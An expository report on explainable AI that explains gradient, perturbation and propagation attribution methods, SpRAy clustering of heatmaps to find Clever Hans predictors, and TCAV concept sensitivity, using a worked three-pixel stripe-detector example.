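# Concept-based explanations as meta-explanations: what they add to perturbation and gradient methods

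## What do perturbation and gradient methods say about one prediction?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a trained model gave a particular answer. Training adjusts a neural network's millions of numerical weights until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples, but people can't tell from the weights alone how the network recognises a zebra. Attribution methods score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, by how much each part mattered to the output. Concept-based explanations report how far the output depended on something a person can name, such as stripes. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) counts concept-based explanations among the "meta-explanations", which describe a model's behaviour at a higher level than a single set of pixel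 scores. Concept methods borrow many of their techniques from attribution, so this report explains attribution first.

A model here is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), for example the score for the class "zebra". An attribution is a list of scores φ₁, …, φ_d, one for each part of the input, and a heatmap is an attribution drawn over the image or text. Gradient methods compute the scores from the derivative of f with respect to the input. Perturbation methods alter or remove parts of the input and record how the output changes.

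### Local and global explanation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define an explanation as a rule that predicts how f responds to certain inputs. The rule may cover a great deal of ground ("rotating the image never changes the answer"), and its faithfulness is then a matter of how often it predicts wrongly. A rule that covers a whole class of inputs, or the whole model, is a global explanation. A local explanation predicts f only in the neighbourhood of one input x₀. Where f is smooth, calculus supplies one straight away, the first-order Taylor expansion:

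f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σᵢ ∂f(x₀)/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

A toy model with three pixels shows the difference. Let each pixel run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let

f(x) = 2|x₁ − x₂| + x₃

The first term is a crude stripe detector that is large when the neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ differ. Pixel x₃ is the brightness of some grass. Image A = (1, 0, 0.5) has a bright pixel beside a dark one, and f(A) = 2.5. Wherever x₁ is larger than x₂, the model is exactly 2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, so three weights are enough to predict its output near A. Where x₂ is larger, the weights on x₁ and x₂ change sign, so no single set of three weights works in both regions.

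The central assumption of the local approach, according to a University of Cambridge lecture, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that real networks are "locally explainable": a single output can have a short and fairly accurate description even though the whole model has none that a person could read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, concede that this assumption may fail, because a model may be so nonlinear around an input that no simple rule fits even there. They also warn that local descriptions do not add up to a global one, since a feature can matter for one input and hardly at all for the model in general, or the reverse.

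### Gradients

The oldest score is the derivative, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, at the input. For image A it is (2, −2, 1). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes it for photographs with a single backward pass through the network, then takes absolute values and keeps the largest across the colour channels to produce a heatmap. The network learned from 1.2 million images whose labels named the objects but didn't locate them. Large gradients still tend to fall on the object. Boxes drawn from the heatmaps had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner, whose training included locations.

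Simonyan and colleagues justified the method by analogy with a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. Fong and Vedaldi used the same example to criticize the method. The gradient of a linear classifier is w for every image, so a photograph of a zebra and a photograph of a blank wall get identical heatmaps. The weights perfectly explain the classifier as a whole, but they cannot show what mattered in one picture. The Taylor expansion around an image x₀ covers every displacement from it, including the brightening of pixels that were black. Samek and Müller similarly object that the gradient explains a change in the prediction but not the prediction itself.

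Multiplying by the input repairs the linear case:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Fong and Vedaldi derive this from deletion. They multiply each pixel by a mask value mᵢ, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 blacks it out, and differentiate the output with respect to the mask at the point where every mᵢ is 1. For a linear classifier the result is wᵢxᵢ, which does depend on the image. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the same product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Image A gets (2, 0, 0.5), and the scores sum to the output, 2.5, because doubling every pixel doubles the toy model's output. The scores don't sum to the output for every function. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses x₁ + x₁x₂² as a test case. At (1, 1) its output is 2, but gradient times input gives (2, 2), which sums to 4.

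Flat stretches are a worse problem for both scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, usually a black image, and collects the gradient all the way along the straight line from the baseline to x:

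φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying its average, ½, by the distance travelled, 2, gives the feature the correct score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′). Papers on attribution call this property completeness, but that word means something else in work on concepts, so "sum rule" is the safer name.

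The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, image A again gets (2, 0, 0.5). With a mid-grey baseline, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it gets (1, 1, 0), so the two stripe pixels score equally and the grass, which is already mid-grey, scores zero. Neither answer is a mistake, because the first compares A with a black image and the second compares it with a uniform grey one. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite experiments in which a zero baseline and an average-image baseline disagreed about the sign of most features' scores. Mathematics does not settle the choice of method either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to meet certain natural requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients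 Attribution Method*, report that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims have since appeared. They prove uniqueness within a defined class of methods, using four other sets of requirements.

### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion needs no calculus. Cover a patch p with some neutral filling, run the model again, and record the drop:

φ_p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to test whether their classifier was recognising the object or just its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, when the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball".

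Covering one patch at a time misses patches that work together. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, therefore removes many parts at once, at random. It first cuts the image into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar colour, or the text into words. It then draws a few thousand random masks z, each a list of ones and zeros marking which parts stay, greys out the rest, and runs the model on every mutilated copy. Finally it fits a linear model g(z) = Σ wᵢzᵢ to the recorded outputs by minimising

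Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output on the copy made with mask z, and the weight π(z) shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. A cap on the number of non-zero wᵢ keeps the result readable, and the surviving wᵢ are the attribution. The procedure treats the model as a sealed box, which makes it slow: explaining one output of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. It can also be revealing. A classifier that told atheist from Christian newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy turned out to lean on words such as "Posting", a piece of the message header. That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

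Ribeiro and colleagues chose the weighting π by feel. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one particular weighting, with no cap or other penalty on the fit, makes the regression return the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. Then

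φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out part i. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure: add the parts one by one in a random order, note how much the output changes when part i arrives, and average over all orders. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one score per part, only this one meets three conditions together. The scores must sum to the output once a fixed starting value is added, absent parts must score zero, and a part's score must never fall when a change to the model raises that part's contribution or leaves it the same.

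The proof assumes v is known, but most models cannot run with a pixel missing, so computing v requires filling in the missing values. Lundberg and Lee average over the values the missing parts would plausibly take given the parts that remain, though they often ignore this dependence to simplify the computation. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent, which pixels never are. Exact calculation also requires 2^d values of v for d features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so in practice programs use sampling.

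Sound methods can disagree even when they use the same values to replace missing features. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value and so sets the output. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

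Fong and Vedaldi let an optimiser choose what to remove. Their method searches for the mask m, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

λ · Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) + f(x₀ altered by m)

The first term penalizes deletion and the second rewards a low score, so the best mask marks a small region whose deletion lowers the score most. Altering a pixel can mean blending it into a constant colour, noise or a blur. For image A, with black as the fill and λ between 0.5 and 2, the best mask deletes only x₁. The search follows the gradient for about 300 steps, so this is both a perturbation method and a gradient method. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the learned mask marked the spoon, and blotting out the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blotting out the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi looked through some of the training images for that class and found more spoons than jars.

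### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, neither differentiates nor deletes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it back layer by layer, under the rule that every layer's relevances sum to the same total:

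f(x) = … = Σ R(units in layer l + 1) = Σ R(units in layer l) = … = Σ R(pixels)

In the basic version a unit k divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it in proportion to what each one sent forward. Unit i, with activation aᵢ and connection weight wᵢₖ, receives

Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

The toy model is a small network of this type. One hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), a second computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), a third passes x₃ along, and the output adds them with weights 2, 2 and 1. For image A, the output of 2.5 splits into 2, 0 and 0.5 at the hidden units. The first unit's 2 then goes entirely to x₁, because x₂ is black and contributes nothing, so the pixels receive (2, 0, 0.5).

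These numbers match those from gradient times input, as expected. Sarpong and Commey list a standard variant of LRP as equivalent to gradient times input for networks that, like this one, use only max(0, ·) units and no constant terms. Bach and colleagues caution that the sum rule alone guarantees little. They construct a division that obeys the rule exactly but gives every pixel the same sign, as though nothing in the image counted against the answer.

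### Three images of a stripe

The other two images in the example are B = (0, 1, 0.5), which has the same stripe reversed, and C = (1, 1, 0.5), which has no stripe.

| Scores for (x₁, x₂, x₃) | A = (1, 0, 0.5) | B = (0, 1, 0.5) | C = (1, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (2, −2, 1) | (−2, 2, 1) | undefined for x₁, x₂ |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0.5) | undefined for x₁, x₂ |
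| Integrated gradients, grey baseline | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | undefined for x₁, x₂ |
| Occlusion with black | (2, 0, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0.5) | (−2, −2, 0.5) |
| Shapley value, black filling | (2, 0, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

The gaps in the last column arise because C lies exactly on the crease x₁ = x₂, where the absolute value has no derivative.

Averaging the gradients of A and B to describe the model's general behavior gives (0, 0, 1). Only the grass remains, although the stripe supplied 2 of the 2.5 points in each image. Each local explanation was exact, but the stripe's gradients cancel because the same property appeared as bright-then-dark in one image and dark-then-bright in the other. (Clustering heatmaps, as some researchers do, is a less crude way to combine them.) Taking the gradients' absolute values first, as Simonyan and colleagues do, prevents the cancellation and gives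 (2, 2, 1), but that map no longer shows that the two pixels had to differ.

The problem with image C is different. Setting x₁ to zero creates a stripe that was not in the original image, which raises the output from 0.5 to 2.5. Occlusion therefore gives x₁ a score of −2, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the bright pixel was evidence against the class. The Shapley value hides this problem because it averages two opposite effects to zero. Adding x₁ to a black image creates a stripe (+2), and adding it beside a bright x₂ removes one (−2).

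Full-sized networks produce such artefacts too. Without safeguards, Fong and Vedaldi's mask search drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup in one image, and in another it made sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Both masks made the network fail without showing what it normally relies on. Blurring instead of blacking out, forcing the mask to be smooth and shifting it slightly at random all reduced the effect. Sundararajan and colleagues worry more generally that a score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like the damaged image. Researchers have devised separate tests of whether a heatmap matches the model at all. Agreement between methods cannot replace these tests, because the methods do not agree much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction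 was below 0.5.

Even a heatmap free of artefacts may not distinguish the stripe detector from a model that only adds up brightness, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. On A and B, the two models have the same outputs, gradient magnitudes, gradient times input, occlusion scores and Shapley values with black filling. On C, however, one returns 0.5 and the other 4.5. The signed gradient or a grey baseline would distinguish them, if the reader thought to try those and could spot the pattern of signs among the 50,000 pixels of an ordinary network input.

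Some properties have no specific location to mark. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of super-pixels can explain because the tint is everywhere. Samek and Müller observe that heatmaps do not show whether features matter singly or only in combination, and do not connect pixels to objects or scenes. People have to make that connection themselves, which "can be difficult and erroneous". The heatmap of image A marks a bright pixel, but the viewer must still guess whether the model responded to the brightness or to the edge.

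## What is a meta-explanation?

Samek and Müller sort the methods of explainable artificial intelligence into four groups: surrogate methods such as LIME, which use a simple stand-in for the model; perturbation methods; propagation methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP); and meta-explanations. They count gradient methods as perturbation methods, since a derivative is the response to a very small change.

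The boundaries between the four groups are loose. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input, is listed under surrogates, but Samek and Müller remark that it could also count as a gradient method. Meta-explanations also don't fit neatly in the list, because they describe the model's general behaviour and may start from attributions of any type. The other three groups all produce an attribution for one prediction and differ only in how they compute it.

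Samek and Müller name two kinds of meta-explanation. One summarises many heatmaps to find patterns in a classifier's decisions. The other describes what a network has learned in "human-friendly concepts". They want these because heatmaps have a low level of abstraction, which leaves the error-prone work of interpretation to the viewer. The right kind of explanation also depends on the audience. A developer may want every pixel's score, while a patient may only want to know that high blood sugar led to the diagnosis. A hospital or a drug regulator may care less about any one patient than about the patterns a system has learned from all of them.

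### Other uses of the word

Fong and Vedaldi call their rules for predicting a model's output "meta-predictors". In that sense every explanation is "meta", including a single heatmap.

Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, use "meta-explanation" for an approach to disagreement between attribution methods. They run several methods on the same prediction and combine the results into one attribution. They guide this with a measure called truthfulness, which checks whether changing a feature moves the output in the direction its attribution score implies. They illustrate the need for this measure with a woman whose loan application scores 70 when the bank requires 75. The explanation gives her co-applicant's income a small influence, so she switches to a co-applicant who earns slightly more, but the application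 still scores 70. However truthful the combined attribution is, it still has one score per feature and covers one prediction.

Baniecki and colleagues proposed "meta-attributions" in 2026, which score how one feature affects another feature's attribution. The three-pixel stripe detector, 2|x₁ − x₂| + x₃, has such an effect. In the image with no stripe, where x₁ and x₂ are both white, blacking out x₂ raises the Shapley value of x₁ from 0 to 2. These scores show that two pixels interact, but they are still scores for pixels. None of these three uses involves the move to a more abstract description that Samek and Müller had in mind.

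### Clever Hans predictors

Much of the work on summarising heatmaps grew out of the practical worry that a model may give right answers by relying on an accidental cue in the data. Such a model is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that became a scientific sensation in Germany around 1900 because he appeared to count. Hans did no arithmetic, and in about 90% of cases he got the answer from the reactions of the person asking. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" was a Clever Hans predictor. Samek and Müller mention another, a network trained on 1,000 categories that had never learned to separate a dumbbell from the arm lifting it.

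Test scores don't expose such a model, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue. Heatmaps can expose it, and sometimes one is enough, but only if somebody happens to check an image that contains the cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) so that nobody would have to look through thousands of heatmaps one by one.

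### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

SpRAy starts with an LRP heatmap for every image of one class. It then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size by summing the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, which leaves 400 numbers per image. (Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.) These numbers measure how much relevance fell in each cell, but not what the image showed there.

Then comes a similarity graph with one node per heatmap. Heatmaps i and j get a link, wᵢⱼ = 1, if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other. Otherwise wᵢⱼ = 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of images. Spectral clustering finds groups in the graph by way of the matrix

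L = D − W

where W holds the links and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. Real graphs seldom fall apart cleanly, so in practice the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero and then a sudden jump, the eigengap. The count of small eigenvalues before the gap is the number of clusters, and a standard algorithm such as k-means, applied to the eigenvectors, assigns each heatmap to one of them. Finally, a person inspects some heatmaps from each cluster and decides what they have in common.

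We can work through the stripe detector by hand with six images that share the same grass. In three of them x₁ is bright and x₂ is black, and in the other three x₂ is bright and x₁ is black. LRP puts the stripe's relevance on x₁ in the first three and on x₂ in the others. With k = 2, each heatmap links only to the two others that have the stripe's relevance on the same pixel. The graph is therefore two separate triangles, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the gap after the second zero indicates two clusters. This is a better summary than the average gradient, in which the stripe vanished, but a person who would call both patterns "a stripe" would want only one cluster.

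### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 types of object. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that applies a linear classifier to statistics about small image patches. The other was a neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.

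The Fisher vector model's heatmaps for "horse" fell into four clusters, which Lapuschkin and colleagues read as four strategies:

- the horse and its rider
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- a source tag, in portrait-format pictures
- the same source tag, in landscape-format pictures

The tag was a small copyright mark near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images had it because they came from the same horse-themed picture library. Researchers had competed on the benchmark for years without noticing it. The network's heatmaps did not split up in this way. The photographs themselves clustered by scene and colour, so clustering the data instead of the explanations would not have revealed the tag.

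A cluster of heatmaps can only suggest what a model uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their hypothesis by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. The Fisher vector model also relied on water to recognise boats. Its heatmaps marked the water, and boats that hid part of it counted as evidence against "boat". It classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

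The horse result was partly a rediscovery, since people inspecting heatmaps by hand had already found the tag. The stronger evidence for SpRAy is a cue, this time used by the neural network, that manual inspection of all 20 classes had missed. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the shorter side of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this typically adds plain blue strips at the top and bottom. SpRAy separated a small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps with strong relevance along those two edges.

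Lapuschkin and colleagues then made the pictures square in five other ways, all of which lowered the average "aeroplane" score for pictures of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue strips lowered it less than cropping or strips of a random colour did. In pictures without an aeroplane, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score. For aeroplanes, however, relatively little of the network's relevance lay outside the object itself, so the network didn't depend mainly on the padding.

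SpRAy can also describe behaviour that isn't faulty. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps from 931 moments in a game of Breakout, in which a network steers a ball at a wall of bricks. The clusters matched phases of play. The largest covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and a smaller one covered the end, when the network had tunnelled through and was keeping the ball above the wall.

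The horse clusters have the same flaw as the toy example. The tag was a single cue, but it appeared in two clusters because its position in the shrunken heatmap depended on the picture's format. The opposite error is also possible, since two different objects in the middle of the frame can produce similar heatmaps and land in one cluster.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can study the eigenvalues of each class when there are 20, but ImageNet has 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore gave each class a separability score, which is high when its clusters of heatmaps are compact and far apart. They compared the scores with their own judgement of whether a class contained a suspicious cue, for the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. The ranking matched their judgement well within the top 20, but did little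 better than chance within the other two sets. A high score is therefore a good hint about where to look first, but a class with a low score may still contain a suspicious cue.

The cues they found included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese lettering across pictures of cartons, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. They also planted cues in a standard set of handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, they coloured 20% of its images and trained a network. Six of the ten networks gave clearly separated clusters. The network trained with coloured eights tended to misclassify other coloured digits as eights, which shows that it had learned the cue, but its separability score was close to zero.

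Anders and colleagues also computed relevance for units in hidden layers and clustered that instead of the pixel heatmaps. Deeper layers respond to a feature more or less wherever it appears, so this reduces the dependence on position. The calculation still doesn't identify which clusters show an accidental cue, so someone who knows what the label is supposed to mean has to judge. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters at the best layer contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the third contained the accidental cue, bare male torsos.

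Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried to use SpRAy for a harder task, labelling each image by whether the cue is present. Many methods for repairing a Clever Hans predictor require these labels. They deliberately kept the data scarce. Most of their sets had 1,000 images for training and validation, divided into four groups by class and cue, and the smallest groups had ten images each. The ovarian follicle set, a medical one, was slightly larger and less severely imbalanced. The percentages below are the share of images in each group formed with SpRAy whose cue label was correct.

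| Images | Accidental cue | Large groups | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of the background | 98.4–100% | 81.8–100% |
| Smiling faces (one of two versions) | Opacity of a watermark | 99.1–99.4% | 20.0–58.3% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 87.3–96.5% | 63.4–76.1% |
| Tissue samples (one of two versions) | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 64.5–99.8% | 81.8% |
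| Blond and non-blond people | Gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |

SpRAy put 30 smiling or unsmiling faces in a small group, and only six of them (20%) belonged there. This surprised Delzer and Bender because a watermark had been the main example in the original work. But every face in their pictures had a watermark and only its opacity varied, which is a much subtler difference than the presence or absence of a tag.

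The good results also took manual work, because automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels. Delzer and Bender had to plot the heatmaps as points on two-dimensional maps, try many settings, and draw the clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

Some of the failures are ambiguous. In the blond-hair data, the points grouped by background colour instead of gender, and in one set of tissue images they grouped by a black bar that covered part of some pictures. Both features correlated with one of the classes in these small samples. The networks may well have learned them, in which case SpRAy found real accidental cues other than the ones Delzer and Bender had planted. Delzer and Bender could not check this because they had no labels for these features. Their test is also stricter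 than the method's intended use by Lapuschkin and colleagues, since a person can notice that a model reacts to a watermark without knowing exactly which pictures trigger the reaction.

### Naming what the network has learned

The second kind of meta-explanation starts with named concepts, whereas in SpRAy the naming comes last. Samek and Müller's main example is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It measures how well each hidden unit of a trained network matches the concepts on a labelled list, so its results are statements such as "this unit responds to stripes".

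Such matching can miss a concept that is split across units, as it is in the stripe detector. One of the detector's two stripe units responds only when the bright pixel comes first, and the other only when the dark pixel does. Each unit misses half of the striped images, so neither matches "striped" well, although their sum matches it perfectly. Concept activation vectors, which Samek and Müller cite as another way to explain a network in concepts, avoid this problem by looking for a direction across all the units of a layer.

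Whether concept methods are meta-explanations is debatable, since they don't explain other explanations. Samek and Müller classify them inconsistently. Their list of methods includes concept methods as a type of meta-explanation, but when they sort explanations by the information they give, they put concept methods under learned representations and apply "meta explanations" only to SpRAy. In their closing remarks, they ask for meta-explanations that aggregate evidence from heatmaps and also describe the model in more abstract, more understandable terms. Neither of their examples does both, since SpRAy groups heatmaps into unnamed clusters and Network Dissection provides names without using heatmaps.

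"Meta" fits both SpRAy and Network Dissection only if it means describing the model at a higher level than the parts of one input. That meaning is reasonable, but it groups together methods with different weaknesses. SpRAy depends on its heatmaps. Delzer and Bender got good clusters from poor-looking heatmaps of the squares and bad clusters from clear heatmaps of faces, and they concluded that good clustering depends on whether heatmaps are alike within a group and different between groups. Network Dissection does not depend on heatmaps, but it can report only the concepts on its list, so it would miss an unexpected feature such as a copyright mark in images of horses. Anders and colleagues make this objection to global methods in general, which measure the effect of features that somebody already expects.

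Matching a unit to a concept also doesn't show whether the concept affects the prediction. A unit may respond only to stripes even if the later layers make no use of it. To find out whether stripes raise the score for "zebra", we have to trace the effect from the hidden layer to the output, and the derivative is an obvious tool for that.

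## How does a model's gradient show that it responds to a concept?

The derivative of a model's output with respect to a pixel shows how the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If an image could also be moved in a "more striped" direction, the derivative in that direction would show how the output changes as the image becomes slightly more striped. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), looks for the concept's direction inside the network and differentiates the output along it. The network does not need retraining, and the concept does not have to be one of its labels.

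### From example pictures to a direction

The analyst starts with two sets of pictures. One shows the concept, for example striped objects of many kinds, and the other is random. Thirty pictures of a concept from a search engine can be enough. The analyst then chooses a layer and splits the network there:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here h(x) is the list of activations of the layer's units for input x, and g is the part of the model after the layer. Both sets of pictures go through h, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV), v. Kim and colleagues scale it to length 1. A simpler method, now common, skips the classifier and gets the vector by subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures.

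Call the three-pixel model's hidden units a (active when x₁ is brighter than x₂), b (active when x₂ is brighter) and c (grass), so that the output is 2a + 2b + c. The striped examples are A = (1, 0, 0.5) and B = (0, 1, 0.5). The plain ones are C = (1, 1, 0.5) and a new image D = (0, 0, 0.5), whose first two pixels are both black. All four have the same grass. In the hidden layer, A becomes (1, 0, 0.5), B becomes (0, 1, 0.5), and both plain images become (0, 0, 0.5). The averages are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0), or at length 1

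v = (1, 1, 0)/√2

A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two sets finds the same direction. For grass, examples that differ only in x₃ give the direction (0, 0, 1).

Nobody can read a CAV like this in a real network, so Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by how closely their activations aligned with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

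### The derivative along the direction

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = lim [g(h(x) + εv) − g(h(x))]/ε = ∇g(h(x)) · v, as ε → 0

The output is normally the class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. In the toy model, the gradient with respect to the hidden units is (2, 2, 1) for every image. Stripe sensitivity is therefore (2 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.83, and grass sensitivity is 1.

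| | A (striped) | B (striped) | C (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the pixels | (2, −2, 1) | (−2, 2, 1) | undefined for x₁, x₂ |
| Gradient for the hidden units | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Stripe sensitivity | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Grass sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of stripe have separate units in the hidden layer, so averaging doesn't erase the stripe there as it did in the pixel gradients. Image C also has a stripe sensitivity of 2.83, although it contains no stripe. Sensitivity measures how the output would change with more of the concept, not how much the concept contributed to this output.

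TCAV is thus a gradient method that uses a concept's direction in place of a pixel. An ordinary pixel gradient is the special case in which the chosen layer is the input and v points along a single pixel. Kim and colleagues also call TCAV "a type of global perturbation method", for much the same reason that Samek and Müller count gradients as perturbations. In TCAV, the small change is a push towards the concept. The method is global because it pools the responses over a whole class.

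However, the push changes the activations inside the network directly, so it may produce activations that no image can produce. In the toy model, a small step along v from image A makes both a and b positive, which would require x₁ to be both brighter and darker than x₂. This does no harm there, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. But the later layers of a deep network may behave differently for activations that no image produces, much as a classifier may react strangely to a photograph with a grey square on it.

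### From one image to a whole class

The TCAV score of a concept for a class is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

If A and B make up the class, stripes and grass both score 1, although the model is almost three times as sensitive to stripes. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it can't rank the two concepts. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes instead. Averaging the sensitivities would give 2.83 for stripes and 1 for grass.

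The toy model is more realistic here than it looks. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the network is linear after the chosen layer, sensitivity to a given CAV is the same for every input, so each CAV's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Many standard image classifiers, including ResNet and Inception, meet this condition at their penultimate layer. An average score of 0.7 from that layer therefore means that 70% of the CAVs gave a positive sensitivity, not that 70% of the images did. A score of 0 may mean either that the concept always counts against the class or that it makes no difference.

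Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones. To screen out meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with the same concept pictures and a new random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the score expected if a direction is as likely to raise the output as to lower it. They also tighten the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In the GoogLeNet image classifier, they used this test to discard CAVs from one layer that had given "dotted" a high score for zebras.

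The test is fairly easy to pass. If each of 500 runs returned either 0 or 1, an average of 0.56 would be enough. Passing shows that the sign of the effect is consistent, but the effect may be small. Every run also reuses the same concept pictures, so a badly chosen set can pass.

A variant, relative TCAV, replaces the random pictures with pictures of comparison concepts. For example, the CAVs for brown hair and black hair point in similar directions, but a CAV trained to separate the two isolates the difference. For zebras, Kim and colleagues trained "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed" together. The result depends on the comparison concepts, so it supports claims such as "stripes matter more than dots" but not claims about stripes alone.

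### Dumbbells, aprons and retinas

Some results on GoogLeNet and Inception V3 were reassuring, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of stripes for zebras. Others revealed associations that were not in the labels. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Earlier researchers had looked at examples and noticed an association between ping-pong balls and one racial group, and scores for concepts of race confirmed it.

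The dumbbell result shows most clearly what TCAV adds. Researchers already suspected that models confused dumbbells with arms, because a synthetic image made to excite a "dumbbell" unit included an arm. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to measure this over the whole dumbbell class. They collected 30 pictures of each of several concepts, and "arms" scored higher for the class than the other concepts did. The score measures sensitivity, however, and Kim and colleagues did not remove the arms from photographs to see whether the predictions changed.

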